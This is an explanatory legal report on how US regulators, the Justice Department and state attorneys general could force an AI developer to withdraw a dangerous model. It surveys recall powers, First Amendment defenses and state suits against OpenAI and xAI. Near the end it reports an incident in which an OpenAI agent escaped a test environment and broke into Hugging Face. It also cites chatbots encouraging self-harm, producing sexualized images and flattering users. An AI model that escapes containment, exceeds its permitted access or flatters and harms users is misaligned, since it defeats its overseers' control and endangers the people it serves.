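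Regulators can more easily reach software inside a physical product, because it can count as a component. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that talked using OpenAI's GPT-4o, had discussed sexual topics with testers and told them where to find knives. FoloToy, which makes the bear, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. If FoloToy had refused to suspend sales, the CPSC could have treated the bear and its software as one product. But an order about the bear would have left GPT-4o available to everyone else.

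A chatbot on a website has no physical product, and the ordinary meaning of "article" suggests that it isn't one. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court considered whether a trade agency could block digital models of teeth that a company sent from Pakistan to Texas over the internet. The court held that "articles" in the Tariff Act means material things, which excludes electronic data. The case concerned a different statute, but a developer would certainly cite it, and could also argue that users of a hosted model receive only a service.

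The argument for the CPSC starts with the definition of a consumer product, which does not contain the word "physical" or "tangible". It covers articles for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment" whether or not anyone pays for them, and people use chatbots at home much as they use other products. Some judges have begun to treat chatbots as products in private lawsuits. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the developer of Character.AI over her son's suicide, to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

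The developer has the better argument under the current wording. The Florida ruling applied state liability law, which does not depend on the word "article". The CPSC also could not rely on a judge to defer to its reading, because the U.S. Supreme Court ended such deference for ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

### Two routes to a recall

If a court accepted that a chatbot was a consumer product, the CPSC would have strong tools. Section 12 of the Act lets it sue in federal court over an "imminently hazardous consumer product", which the U.S. Code defines as one presenting an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The judge can order temporary or permanent measures, including a recall. The CPSC does not have to compare the costs and benefits of these measures before it sues.

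Section 15 lets the CPSC order a recall itself. The U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* requires the agency to offer a hearing and then find that a product presents a substantial risk of injury to the public because it has a defect or violates a safety rule. The agency can then order the company to stop distributing the product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund what it has sold. While the case continues, the agency can ask a judge to halt distribution for up to 30 days at a time. If a company defies a recall order, the U.S. Code's *Injunctive enforcement and seizure* lets the CPSC or the attorney general ask a court to enforce the order.

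The CPSC can skip the hearing by combining the two routes. Once it has notified the manufacturer, determined that the product is imminently hazardous and filed a Section 12 suit, it can immediately order the manufacturer, distributors and retailers to stop distribution. It has to cancel the order if the judge later decides that the product is not imminently hazardous. This is close to what the official in the invented case needs, because the agency could file suit on Friday night and issue its order on Saturday, naming the cloud resellers as well as the developer.

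The CPSC almost never uses Section 12. On July 22, 2026, it sued over Lakkzoom immersion water heaters, which people put in bathtubs and pools. This was the agency's first use of the section in nearly 40 years, according to CPSC (2026). The defendants were two Chinese companies, according to CBS News' *DOJ sues 2 Chinese companies over immersion water heaters* (2026). Although the government alleged that the heaters had started hundreds of fires in homes, the CPSC still had to ask a federal court in Washington, D.C., to order a recall and block their import and sale, according to Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters*.

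Section 12 suits the chatbot that encourages self-harm better than the model that helps with cyberattacks, because encouraging self-harm plainly creates a risk of death. A cyberattack that empties bank accounts does not cause the kind of injury the section covers. An attack that shuts down a hospital might, but the CPSC would have to show that such an attack was imminent and explain why the risk came from a consumer product. In both cases, the company would go to a judge over the weekend to block the order, arguing that its model is not an "article", and would have a good chance of winning.

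### Five years of litigation with Amazon

A contested recall under Section 15 takes years. On July 14, 2021, the CPSC authorized a complaint against Amazon over products that other sellers offered through its warehouses, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. The main dispute was whether Amazon was a distributor or only provided services to the sellers.

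An administrative law judge heard the case first. In July 2024, the commissioners decided that Amazon was a distributor, but they only ordered it to submit plans for notifying customers and removing the products, CPSC explained. The final order came on January 16, 2025, three and a half years after the complaint. Its terms include refunds for customers who prove they have destroyed or disposed of the products, and monthly progress reports for five years, according to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*.

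Amazon sued the CPSC in March 2025 and complained that the agency had "granted itself summary judgment" and had singled out one company instead of clarifying the law through a general rule (Amazon, 2025). A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the challenge on November 24, 2026, more than five years after the CPSC began its case against Amazon. Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reported that the CPSC's orders covered more than 400,000 products.

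The ruling helps the CPSC somewhat, because the judge let it apply a 1972 law to a modern online business. But the products in that case were ordinary goods, such as hair dryers, and nobody disputed that they were "articles" under the law. An AI developer would dispute both whether the law covers the company and whether its model is an article. It could also argue, as Amazon did, that the CPSC should not make new policy through a case against a single company.

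### The CPSC's condition in late 2026

The CPSC would have trouble taking on such a case. President Trump fired its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. A district judge reinstated them, but a federal appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026). The district judge closed the case on November 30, citing that decision and the Supreme Court's June ruling on FTC commissioners (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

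The agency also lacked a quorum until September 8, 2026, when the second of two new commissioners joined Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*. It filed the water-heater suit before then, so the defendants may have another objection. Now that the agency has three members, two are enough to conduct business.

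People disagree about how well the CPSC works. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reported that after more than a year of cuts, former employees feared the agency was weaker than ever. The CPSC says that in October 2026 its inspector general credited its leadership with correcting long-standing management problems. Better management would help with ordinary recalls, but the CPSC would still lack experts who can test a frontier AI model and would have to borrow them from Commerce or the National Security Agency.

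### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle part of the argument over software by classing AI systems as products under a new federal liability law. Injured people, states and the US attorney general could then sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. Congress has not passed the bill.

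The bill would affect withdrawals mainly indirectly, because a developer that faced large damages would have more reason to pull a dangerous model early. It would not amend the Consumer Product Safety Act, so the CPSC would gain no new power to order a recall. While the bill is pending, the CPSC could cite it to argue that legislators from both parties already think of AI as a product, and a developer could cite it, like the Remote Access Security Act, as a sign of a gap in current law.

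### Regulators with stronger powers

The CPSC has to prepare a lawsuit before it can stop sales quickly, but the FDA and the FAA do not. NHTSA can usually get a manufacturer to recall a vehicle without going to court. The table compares the four agencies and what their orders would cover if a product included a general-purpose model.

| Agency | What it regulates | What it must find to force action | Dated example | What an order would reach |
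|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Consumer articles and their components | An imminent risk of death or severe injury, or a substantial hazard after a hearing | Suit over immersion water heaters, July 2026 | A toy or appliance that uses the model |
| FDA | Medical devices, including some software | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | Order to Philips to notify patients about recalled breathing machines, March 2022 | A medical app that uses the model |
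| NHTSA | Motor vehicles and their equipment | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | Tesla's Autopilot recall, December 2023 | The software in the car |
| FAA | Aircraft, their parts and the airlines that fly them | An air safety emergency that requires immediate action | Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | The aircraft or the system on board |

The FDA's power over medical devices comes closest to an order to withdraw a deployed AI model. If the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing it immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company gets an informal hearing within ten days, and the FDA can then turn the order into a recall.

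In practice, the FDA usually negotiates. Philips voluntarily recalled millions of breathing machines in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down and release particles that patients might inhale. Nine months later, the FDA decided that many patients still had not heard about the recall and ordered the company to notify them properly. Recalls of medical software can be much less disruptive. In August 2017, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States that hackers might have been able to reprogram. Patients only had to visit a clinic for an update that took about three minutes.

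### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, in August 2021 after several cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators came to believe that the system did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla disagreed with their analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall more than two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads.

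Tesla sent an update over the internet that added warnings and further checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Owners kept their cars and Autopilot. In vehicle law, a recall means notifying owners and fixing a defect, so a software recall is often more like adding a filter to an AI model than withdrawing it. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash.

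Tesla's consent mattered because NHTSA's formal process is slow. The agency has to investigate, announce an initial decision, hear the company's response and make a final decision, which the company can challenge in court. In May 2023, ARC Automotive refused to recall about 67 million airbag inflators that could explode. NHTSA still had not made a final decision at the end of 2024.

Tesla began adding Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, to its cars in July 2025. If Grok dangerously distracted drivers, NHTSA could seek a recall that removed it from the dashboard. Drivers could still open Grok on their phones, because a phone app is not part of the car.

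### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA has shown how fast a regulator can move. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. Other countries grounded the aircraft within two days of the second crash, while the FAA said it had found no basis for doing so. On March 13, new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly, and the FAA issued an emergency order that day. The order prohibited American airlines from flying the MAX and everyone else from flying it in US territory.

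The statute behind the order lets the FAA act "with or without notice" when it believes an air safety emergency needs immediate action. The agency did not have to prove its case to a judge or get Boeing's agreement first. The grounding lasted 20 months, while Boeing redesigned flight-control software that had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

This power works because an airline needs FAA certificates for itself and its aircraft, so an emergency order withdraws permission the government has granted. The FAA also knew which airlines flew the MAX and could see whether any of them disobeyed. By contrast, a developer needs no federal certificate to run a general-purpose model.

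If an airline used an AI model to plan maintenance and the model made dangerous mistakes, the FAA could make the airline stop relying on it. The order would protect passengers but would not affect the model's other customers.

### A chatbot for therapy

A regulator's authority can depend heavily on how a company describes its product, as it does with therapy chatbots. Federal drug and device law defines a device as something its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer this intent from the product's advertising, design and distribution.

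Suppose a startup builds an app on a general-purpose model and advertises it as a treatment for depression. The app is very likely a medical device. If it encouraged patients to harm themselves, the FDA could order the startup to stop offering it, and the startup would have to obey before its hearing. The FDA has cleared some software of this kind, including Rejoyn in 2024, a prescription app for depression that gives patients set exercises and lessons instead of open-ended conversation.

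Suppose the startup calls the same app a "companion for everyday stress". In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. The startup would claim this exclusion. The FDA could still reject the startup's description if the company had trained the chatbot to deliver therapy for depression or had paid for advertisements beside searches for antidepressants. But the agency would have to gather that evidence, which could easily take longer than a weekend.

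The FDA would find it harder to regulate the developer of the underlying model. The developer sells a tool for writing, programming and answering questions, and its terms may tell users not to rely on it for medical care. Millions of people may discuss their depression with it anyway. The FDA could argue that the developer knows this and profits from it, but knowing how people use a product is weaker evidence of intent than making a medical claim. The FDA made a similar argument in the 1990s when it tried to regulate cigarettes because manufacturers knew people smoked for the effects of nicotine. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco, mainly because Congress had repeatedly dealt with tobacco through other laws.

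The FDA could also call the model a component of the startup's device, since the statutory definition of a device includes components. That argument would be reasonable if the developer had made a special version for therapy apps, but weak if the startup used a standard model through an ordinary API. The FDA normally holds the maker of the finished device responsible for the software it chooses to use. An order against the startup would therefore end one app, but its former patients could still have almost the same conversations with the model directly.

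Companies have a reason to avoid medical claims, because a company that says it offers treatment comes under a regulator that can stop its product, and it may avoid this by offering the same people general conversation instead. Woebot Health closed its therapy chatbot in June 2025, and its founder attributed the decision largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

### How recalls came to rest on consent

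The FDA's history with food and drugs shows that a government can remove dangerous products for decades without a general recall power, but that it depends heavily on companies' cooperation to do so.

In the fall of 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous solvent. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. The FDA could seize the product only because its label was false, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis to act. Massengill first asked its customers to return the medicine but did not tell them it was dangerous, and it sent a clearer warning only after the FDA insisted. Inspectors then traced most of the 240 gallons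 by visiting doctors, pharmacists and patients.

Congress passed a much stronger drug law in 1938, but the law did not include a general recall power. The FDA could seize goods, ask a court for an injunction or seek criminal charges. For most foods and drugs, it asked the company to carry out a recall, and companies usually agreed.

In 2017 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 30 food recalls and found that companies had begun them an average of 57 days after the FDA learned of the danger. Congress had already given the FDA the power to order food recalls in January 2011, after a series of deadly outbreaks. The agency must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food, and the agency offers it a hearing within two days before requiring a recall.

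The FDA did not issue its first mandatory food recall order until April 2018. It had found salmonella in products containing kratom, a plant that people take for pain and other purposes, and the manufacturer, Triangle Pharmanaturals of Nevada, would not cooperate. In at least two earlier cases, companies recalled their products after the FDA formally threatened to order a recall. The power may therefore be useful even though the FDA rarely issues an order, because companies now expect one if they refuse to act voluntarily.

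The FDA has no general power to order drug recalls. It can order recalls of some categories, including biological products such as vaccines and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids. For other drugs, it can withdraw approval, but a company can contest the decision for years. In October 2020, the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The manufacturer fought the proposal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

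The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an imminent hazard. In July 1977 Secretary Joseph Califano used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. He gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments before the suspension took full effect. Hospitals that relied on a withdrawn AI model would also need time to replace it, although few could keep using it that long if the model itself were the danger.

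### Why companies agree and whether AI developers would

A company that refuses a recall usually expects consequences worse than the recall itself. The FDA can ask courts to seize its products, and prosecutors can charge its executives, even those who did not know about a violation. Injured customers can use the refusal as evidence in their lawsuits. Stores may stop selling the product. Many companies also need the agency to approve their next product, so they have reason to stay on good terms with it.

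A regulator's public warning can be enough by itself to get a company to recall a product. In April 2021 the CPSC warned families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after reports of children being pulled underneath it, including one who died. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but less than three weeks later it agreed to a recall, and its chief executive apologized for the delay.

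An agency also needs good evidence to issue a public warning. In September 2026 a federal judge told the CPSC to reconsider its warning against weighted blankets for babies because the agency had not adequately explained its position, according to Law360's *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets*. An agency that based a warning about an AI model only on classified tests could expect a similar challenge.

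According to the CPSC, federal law prohibits anyone from selling a product that its maker has recalled in consultation with the agency, even if the recall was voluntary. Stores therefore cannot sell their remaining stock. No similar rule applies to cloud companies that resell AI models.

Companies must also tell the CPSC immediately if they learn that a product may have a dangerous defect. Peloton paid $19 million in 2023, partly because it had reported the treadmill problem too late. No federal law imposes the same duty on developers of general-purpose models, so officials may learn about a danger only from outside testers or the news.

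Some of the other pressures apply to AI. A developer that kept a chatbot online after learning that it encouraged suicide would risk large damages and bad publicity. That helps explain why companies have sometimes withdrawn models voluntarily. Since the summer of 2026, leading developers have also had reason to worry that officials might delay their next release. These pressures are weaker when the danger is a cyberattack, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

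An AI developer also has much less reason than a food company to agree to a recall, unless it has a safe earlier version to sell in the meantime. A food company has to find and destroy a contaminated batch in thousands of stores, but it can sell the next one. A developer can easily withdraw a hosted model, but it may lose its most valuable product with no date for bringing it back. It has even less reason to agree if competitors offer a similar model and face no pressure to withdraw it.

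## Injunction suits by the Justice Department and the states

If a developer refuses to withdraw a model and no regulator can recall it, the Justice Department could ask a federal judge to order the company to stop serving it. The department would have to name a legal right that the company is violating, but no federal statute makes it unlawful simply to offer a dangerous AI model. State attorneys general can sue more easily, because state consumer protection and nuisance laws let them seek injunctions against almost any company that does business with their residents. At least ten states had sued OpenAI by mid-November 2026.

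### The Debs case

The federal government once won an injunction without relying on a specific statute. In June 1894, members of the American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman sleeping cars, to support strikers at the Pullman company. Rail traffic through Chicago nearly stopped. On July 2 the Justice Department obtained an injunction ordering union president Eugene Debs and other leaders to stop interfering with the mail and interstate trains. The judge jailed them for disobeying it.

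The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the injunction in *In re Debs* (1895). The lower court had relied on antitrust law, but the justices ruled on a broader ground. They reasoned that the Constitution puts interstate commerce and the mail under federal care, so the government may ask its own courts to remove an obstruction to either. They compared the strike to a public nuisance, such as a person blocking a highway.

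An official could argue that cyberattacks obstruct interstate commerce at least as badly as the rail strike in *In re Debs*. But Debs and his colleagues organized the obstruction themselves, while an AI developer would compare itself to a shop that sold tools to the strikers. The government would have a better case if the deployed model were breaking into computer networks without anyone telling it to, because the company would then be running the system that caused the harm.

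Later courts have been reluctant to read *Debs* broadly. In 1979 the Justice Department sued Philadelphia over police brutality, and a federal appeals court ruled the next year that the department could not bring such a case without a statute. Congress passed one in 1994. In October 2021 a federal judge in Texas relied partly on *Debs* to block the state's abortion law, but an appeals court suspended the order two days later, and the Supreme Court never settled the question. The Justice Department could cite *Debs* in a suit over an AI model, but it would need a judge to extend a much-criticized precedent to a new industry.

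### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article

The government has also asked judges to stop the spread of information it considered dangerous. On June 13, 1971, *The New York Times* began publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, known as the Pentagon Papers. The Justice Department sued two days later, and the same day a judge ordered the newspaper to pause publication while he considered the case.

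On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times v. United States*. The Court said the government carries a heavy burden when it asks for a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and that the government had not met that burden. Every justice wrote a separate opinion. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justices Byron White and Thurgood Marshall stressed that Congress had not authorized such an injunction, and Marshall pointed out that Congress had rejected similar proposals in 1917 and 1957.

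The government therefore lost partly because of the First Amendment and partly because it had no statute. It would also lack a statute in a suit over a model, whether or not a judge considered the model's answers speech. Still, the *Times* did not publish the documents for 15 days. A judge worried about national security may issue a temporary order before examining the law, which could be enough if an official needs a model offline for only a few days.

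The government did win an injunction in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to pass on secret information about nuclear weapons design with reason to believe that it will harm the United States, and lets the attorney general ask for an injunction. Judge Robert Warren granted one on March 26, 1979. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because a statute allowed the government to seek this injunction and because he thought the article could help another country build the bomb sooner.

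No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

*Progressive* suggests that the Justice Department has a statute it can use if a model gives its users secret nuclear weapons designs. The injunction would most naturally cover answers containing those designs, but the department could ask for a full suspension if the company's filters did not stop them. Congress has passed no similar law for information that helps people carry out cyberattacks, so the case would help the department much less against the model in the invented example.

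### The fraud injunction statute

Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the attorney general can sue to stop certain crimes that are under way or about to happen, chiefly mail, wire, bank and health care fraud. A judge can issue a restraining order before trial and take any other action needed to prevent a "continuing and substantial injury". Because the statute expressly authorizes the Justice Department to bring these suits, the government avoids the problem it had in *Debs*.

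The Justice Department has used injunction suits to shut down criminals' computer systems. In April 2011 it sued the operators of Coreflood, a program that had infected more than two million computers and stolen banking passwords. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' servers with its own, which then sent infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program.

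The department has also used the statute against a company that carried other people's fraudulent calls. In January 2020 it sued the owners of TollFreeDeals, which connected huge numbers of internet calls to American phones, including calls from scammers posing as government officials. A judge in New York granted a preliminary injunction two months later. The owners had received many warnings about the calls but kept doing business with the callers.

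A developer whose model writes convincing messages for swindlers would say that it has millions of honest customers and does not want the dishonest ones. Fraud requires intent, so the government would need evidence that the company knew what particular customers were doing and chose to keep serving them. With that evidence, a judge would probably order the company to close those accounts. The government might also argue that executives had defrauded paying customers by lying about the model's safety, but the company could respond by correcting its advertising.

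Section 1345 does not cover hacking by itself. In 2015 the Justice Department asked Congress to extend its injunction powers because criminals were using networks of hijacked computers for attacks that involved neither fraud nor wiretapping. A model that helps attackers disable a hospital's computers could fall outside the statute for the same reason.

### Whether a model's weights and answers are speech

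A developer fighting an injunction would almost certainly raise the First Amendment. It would have to argue that the model's weights or answers are protected speech, that an order to withdraw the model is a prior restraint, and that the government cannot justify the restraint.

The argument that weights are protected speech starts with *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court held that code is speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But the court upheld an injunction against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the injunction targeted what the program did when someone ran it. Weights are harder to defend than source code, since nobody can read an idea from billions of numbers. Researchers do study and modify weights, however, so a developer that publishes them has a stronger claim than one that keeps them secret.

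For a hosted model, the free speech argument is about the model's answers. Because no person writes or approves individual answers, the government could say that there is no speaker whose rights the order would violate. The company can reply that its employees, somewhat like editors, decided through training what the model should and should not express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they choose which posts to show. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the decision but questioned whether this would still be true if a company left the choices to an AI system.

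The company could rely on its users' right to receive information, which would avoid the problem of identifying a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist publications from abroad, and it did not decide whether the foreign senders had any rights. A student who asks a model about the French Revolution has a similar interest in reading the answer.

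The judge in the Character.AI suicide case considered both arguments in May 2025. At that early stage, she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count. But she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

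A First Amendment defense is harder to make for models that act on a user's computer than for models that only write. The company in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) sold software that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures, and advertised that they should follow the signals without thinking. A federal appeals court held that the signals, as marketed, were not protected speech because customers used them mechanically. An AI agent that finds a weakness in a network and breaks in may communicate nothing to a person before the damage occurs.

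### Prior restraint or regulation of a product

Even if a model's answers are speech, an order that stops them is not always a prior restraint. To argue that it is one, the developer would rely on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a county prosecutor used it against a paper that had accused local officials of corruption. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it punished past articles by banning future ones. An order to withdraw a model would similarly prevent millions of harmless answers because of some dangerous ones.

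The government would rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials closed an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure did not raise a First Amendment problem, since the state was responding to illegal conduct and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. The government could likewise say it was suspending a tool because it breaks into computers, regardless of any views expressed in its output.

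The government has a more recent example in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, although 170 million Americans used the app. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied. They used a less demanding test than they would for a ban on particular ideas, because Congress was worried about a foreign adversary's access to users' data. They found that an important interest justified the law and that the law was reasonably limited to serving that interest.

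A judge would probably look at how the model causes harm. If it carries out attacks itself, or writes attack code that works without further human effort, the order resembles a product safety measure. If it only explains hacking techniques that a person must learn and apply, the order looks more like a ban on a textbook. The chatbot that encourages self-harm is an awkward case because all the harm comes from words, although officials could aim an injunction at design choices such as failing to check users' ages.

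The government's burden depends on which standard the court applies. Under the Pentagon Papers standard, it would probably lose if its case rested on predictions about what unknown attackers might do. Under the test in the TikTok case, it would have a reasonable chance of winning with good evidence, though a judge would ask why a filter was not enough. Congress also passed the TikTok law after years of hearings and classified briefings, while the Justice Department would be asking a judge to accept its claim of danger over a weekend.

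### What the states can ask for

State attorneys general can sue under state law without relying on *Debs*. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones, in laws that resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act. Attorneys general can also sue over a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community.

Courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that a manufacturer cannot control a product after selling it. An AI developer would have difficulty making that argument about a hosted model, because it controls the model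 every time someone uses it.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The state accused them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence and make teenagers dependent on it. In its list of requested remedies, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes permanent injunctions that would stop OpenAI from:

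- continuing the practices that Florida considers unfair, deceptive or a nuisance;
- collecting data from children under 13 without telling their parents and getting verifiable consent;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them.

Florida also asked for damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation. The penalties could be very large because the state has millions of users.

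The state comes closest to seeking withdrawal when it asks the court to find that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida constitutes a public nuisance." A judge who made that finding could consider ending distribution in Florida, since the usual remedy for a nuisance is to remove it. But the state did not ask for that outright. It also argued that OpenAI could have used "reasonably feasible alternative designs" and still offered a chatbot, which would give a judge a good reason to order a redesign instead.

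OpenAI's side moved the case to federal court. Dickerson (2026) reported on September 14, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had sent it back. Florida had tried to prevent the move by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims, but the dispute over which court should hear the case still took up much of the summer.

On September 28 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the same county court for a temporary injunction, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. It would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI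 Development* (2026) quotes the state's description of the technology as a "reckless, unacceptably risky product". Adults could keep using the existing models, so even this emergency request was for a restriction rather than a withdrawal.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only once it had more safeguards (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). On the day of Uthmeier's request, the company also canceled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal testing had raised safety concerns. Like Intuit's withdrawal of its advertisements, these steps make it harder to persuade a judge that an injunction is needed.

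### The eight-state action and California's suit

On October 14, 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed coordinated suits in their own courts. They accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust through flattery and false compassion, and of hiding its dangers. The states asked for penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to modify ChatGPT and protect users better, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026). Some also sought to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI could show that they were aligned with human values. Arkansas sought a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026).

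OpenAI may worry more about how much the suits could cost it than about the injunctions. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

California's suit followed a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In early August a coalition of attorneys general led by Iowa asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had deceived the public about safety and that developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards was a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make the company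 change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

The break-in happened during testing, so the most direct remedy would be an order requiring safer testing, which could leave every deployed model online. California could seek a broader order if it showed that a public model behaved the same way.

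### California's demand to xAI over Grok

A state can sometimes get a company to change its product quickly without suing. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared nearly naked. On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation in its replies to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation the same day.

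Two days later Bonta sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. He gave the company five days to show what it was doing about the problem. Thirty-five attorneys general sent xAI a similar demand on January 23. The new limits did not fully work. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualized images in most of their tests, even when the reporters said the person had not consented.

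Bonta's demand covered one use of the model, and Americans could use Grok throughout the dispute. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok altogether in January and restored access after X promised better safeguards. The law supported Bonta's demand more clearly than it would in most AI cases, because sexual images of children are illegal and California had just strengthened its law on sexual deepfakes. The company had begun to restrict the feature before his letter arrived, so it is hard to tell how much the letter achieved.

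### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws specifically about the most powerful models, but neither gives an official a clear power to withdraw one.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not expressly authorize a judge to order a developer to stop offering a model.

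Bonta might get around this by using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets him seek an injunction against any "unlawful" business practice. If a company had promised in its framework to withdraw a model in certain circumstances, and kept it online when those circumstances arose, he could ask a judge to enforce the promise. The company would answer that the legislature chose fines as the remedy. It could point to SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have allowed the attorney general to seek injunctions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

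New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace the ban with disclosure and reporting duties close to California's. New York's attorney general can separately ask a judge to stop a business activity that involves repeated violations of the law, but an isolated reporting failure would be a weak reason to take a model offline.

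### How one state's injunction could affect the whole country

Suppose 2 million of the 25 million American users in the invented case live in Florida, and a Florida judge orders the company to stop serving them. The company can block most of them by IP address, though some would get around the block. The other 23 million users could keep using the model.

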